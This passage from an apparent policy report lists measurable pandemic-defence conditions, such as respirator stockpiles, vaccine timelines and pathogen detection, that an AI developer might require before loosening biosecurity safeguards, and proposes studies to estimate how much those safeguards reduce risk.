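A developer could set measurable conditions for counting pandemic defences in its decisions. The table gives possible ones, with the latest comparable result.

| Defence | Possible condition | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators | All 27 million vital American workers can get one within a day, and a drill shows that most can wear it properly through a shift | About 7.1 million within reach |
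| Indoor air | Untrained households cut airborne particles 1,000-fold using published instructions | About 30-fold in a preliminary test |
| Detection | Monitors find an unknown pathogen before 0.1% of people have caught it, in repeated blind tests | A forecast of 1% by the end of 2025 |
| Vaccines | A matched vaccine gains authorisation within 100 days in a real outbreak, and vital workers receive it within weeks | First Bundibugyo doses for people at risk on day 197, in a trial |
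| Antivirals | Each priority viral family has two drugs with different targets, human safety data and stored courses | No such pair for most viral families |

Some institutional conditions would be easier to check before an outbreak. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance who will pay for trials and early manufacture. They also recommend that other countries shorten their own review once one trusted regulator has granted an emergency authorisation. An inspector could confirm that these agreements exist, though only an exercise would show how fast they work.

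Meeting the conditions in the United States alone would not be enough. The country has about 4% of the world's population. A leading AI model has users in many countries, and a pandemic could start in any of them. A developer that counted only American deaths could pass the break-even test and still increase the expected number of deaths worldwide.

Developers would also need a better estimate of k. Researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with current models, comparing novices who use a model with its normal safeguards to others who use the same model without them. A new survey could ask experts about AI safeguards and DNA screening separately. If independent studies found that the safeguards made almost no difference, developers would have a reason to loosen them even if defences were poor. If the studies found that removing the safeguards would triple the risk, defences would have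 to prevent at least two thirds of expected deaths per pandemic, counting the deadliest pathogens as well as the likely ones.

Any loosening of AI safeguards based on these defences should also expire unless inspectors confirm each year that the equipment still exists and works. Filters for elastomeric respirators may last only five years in storage, and a government can cancel a vaccine programme much sooner.
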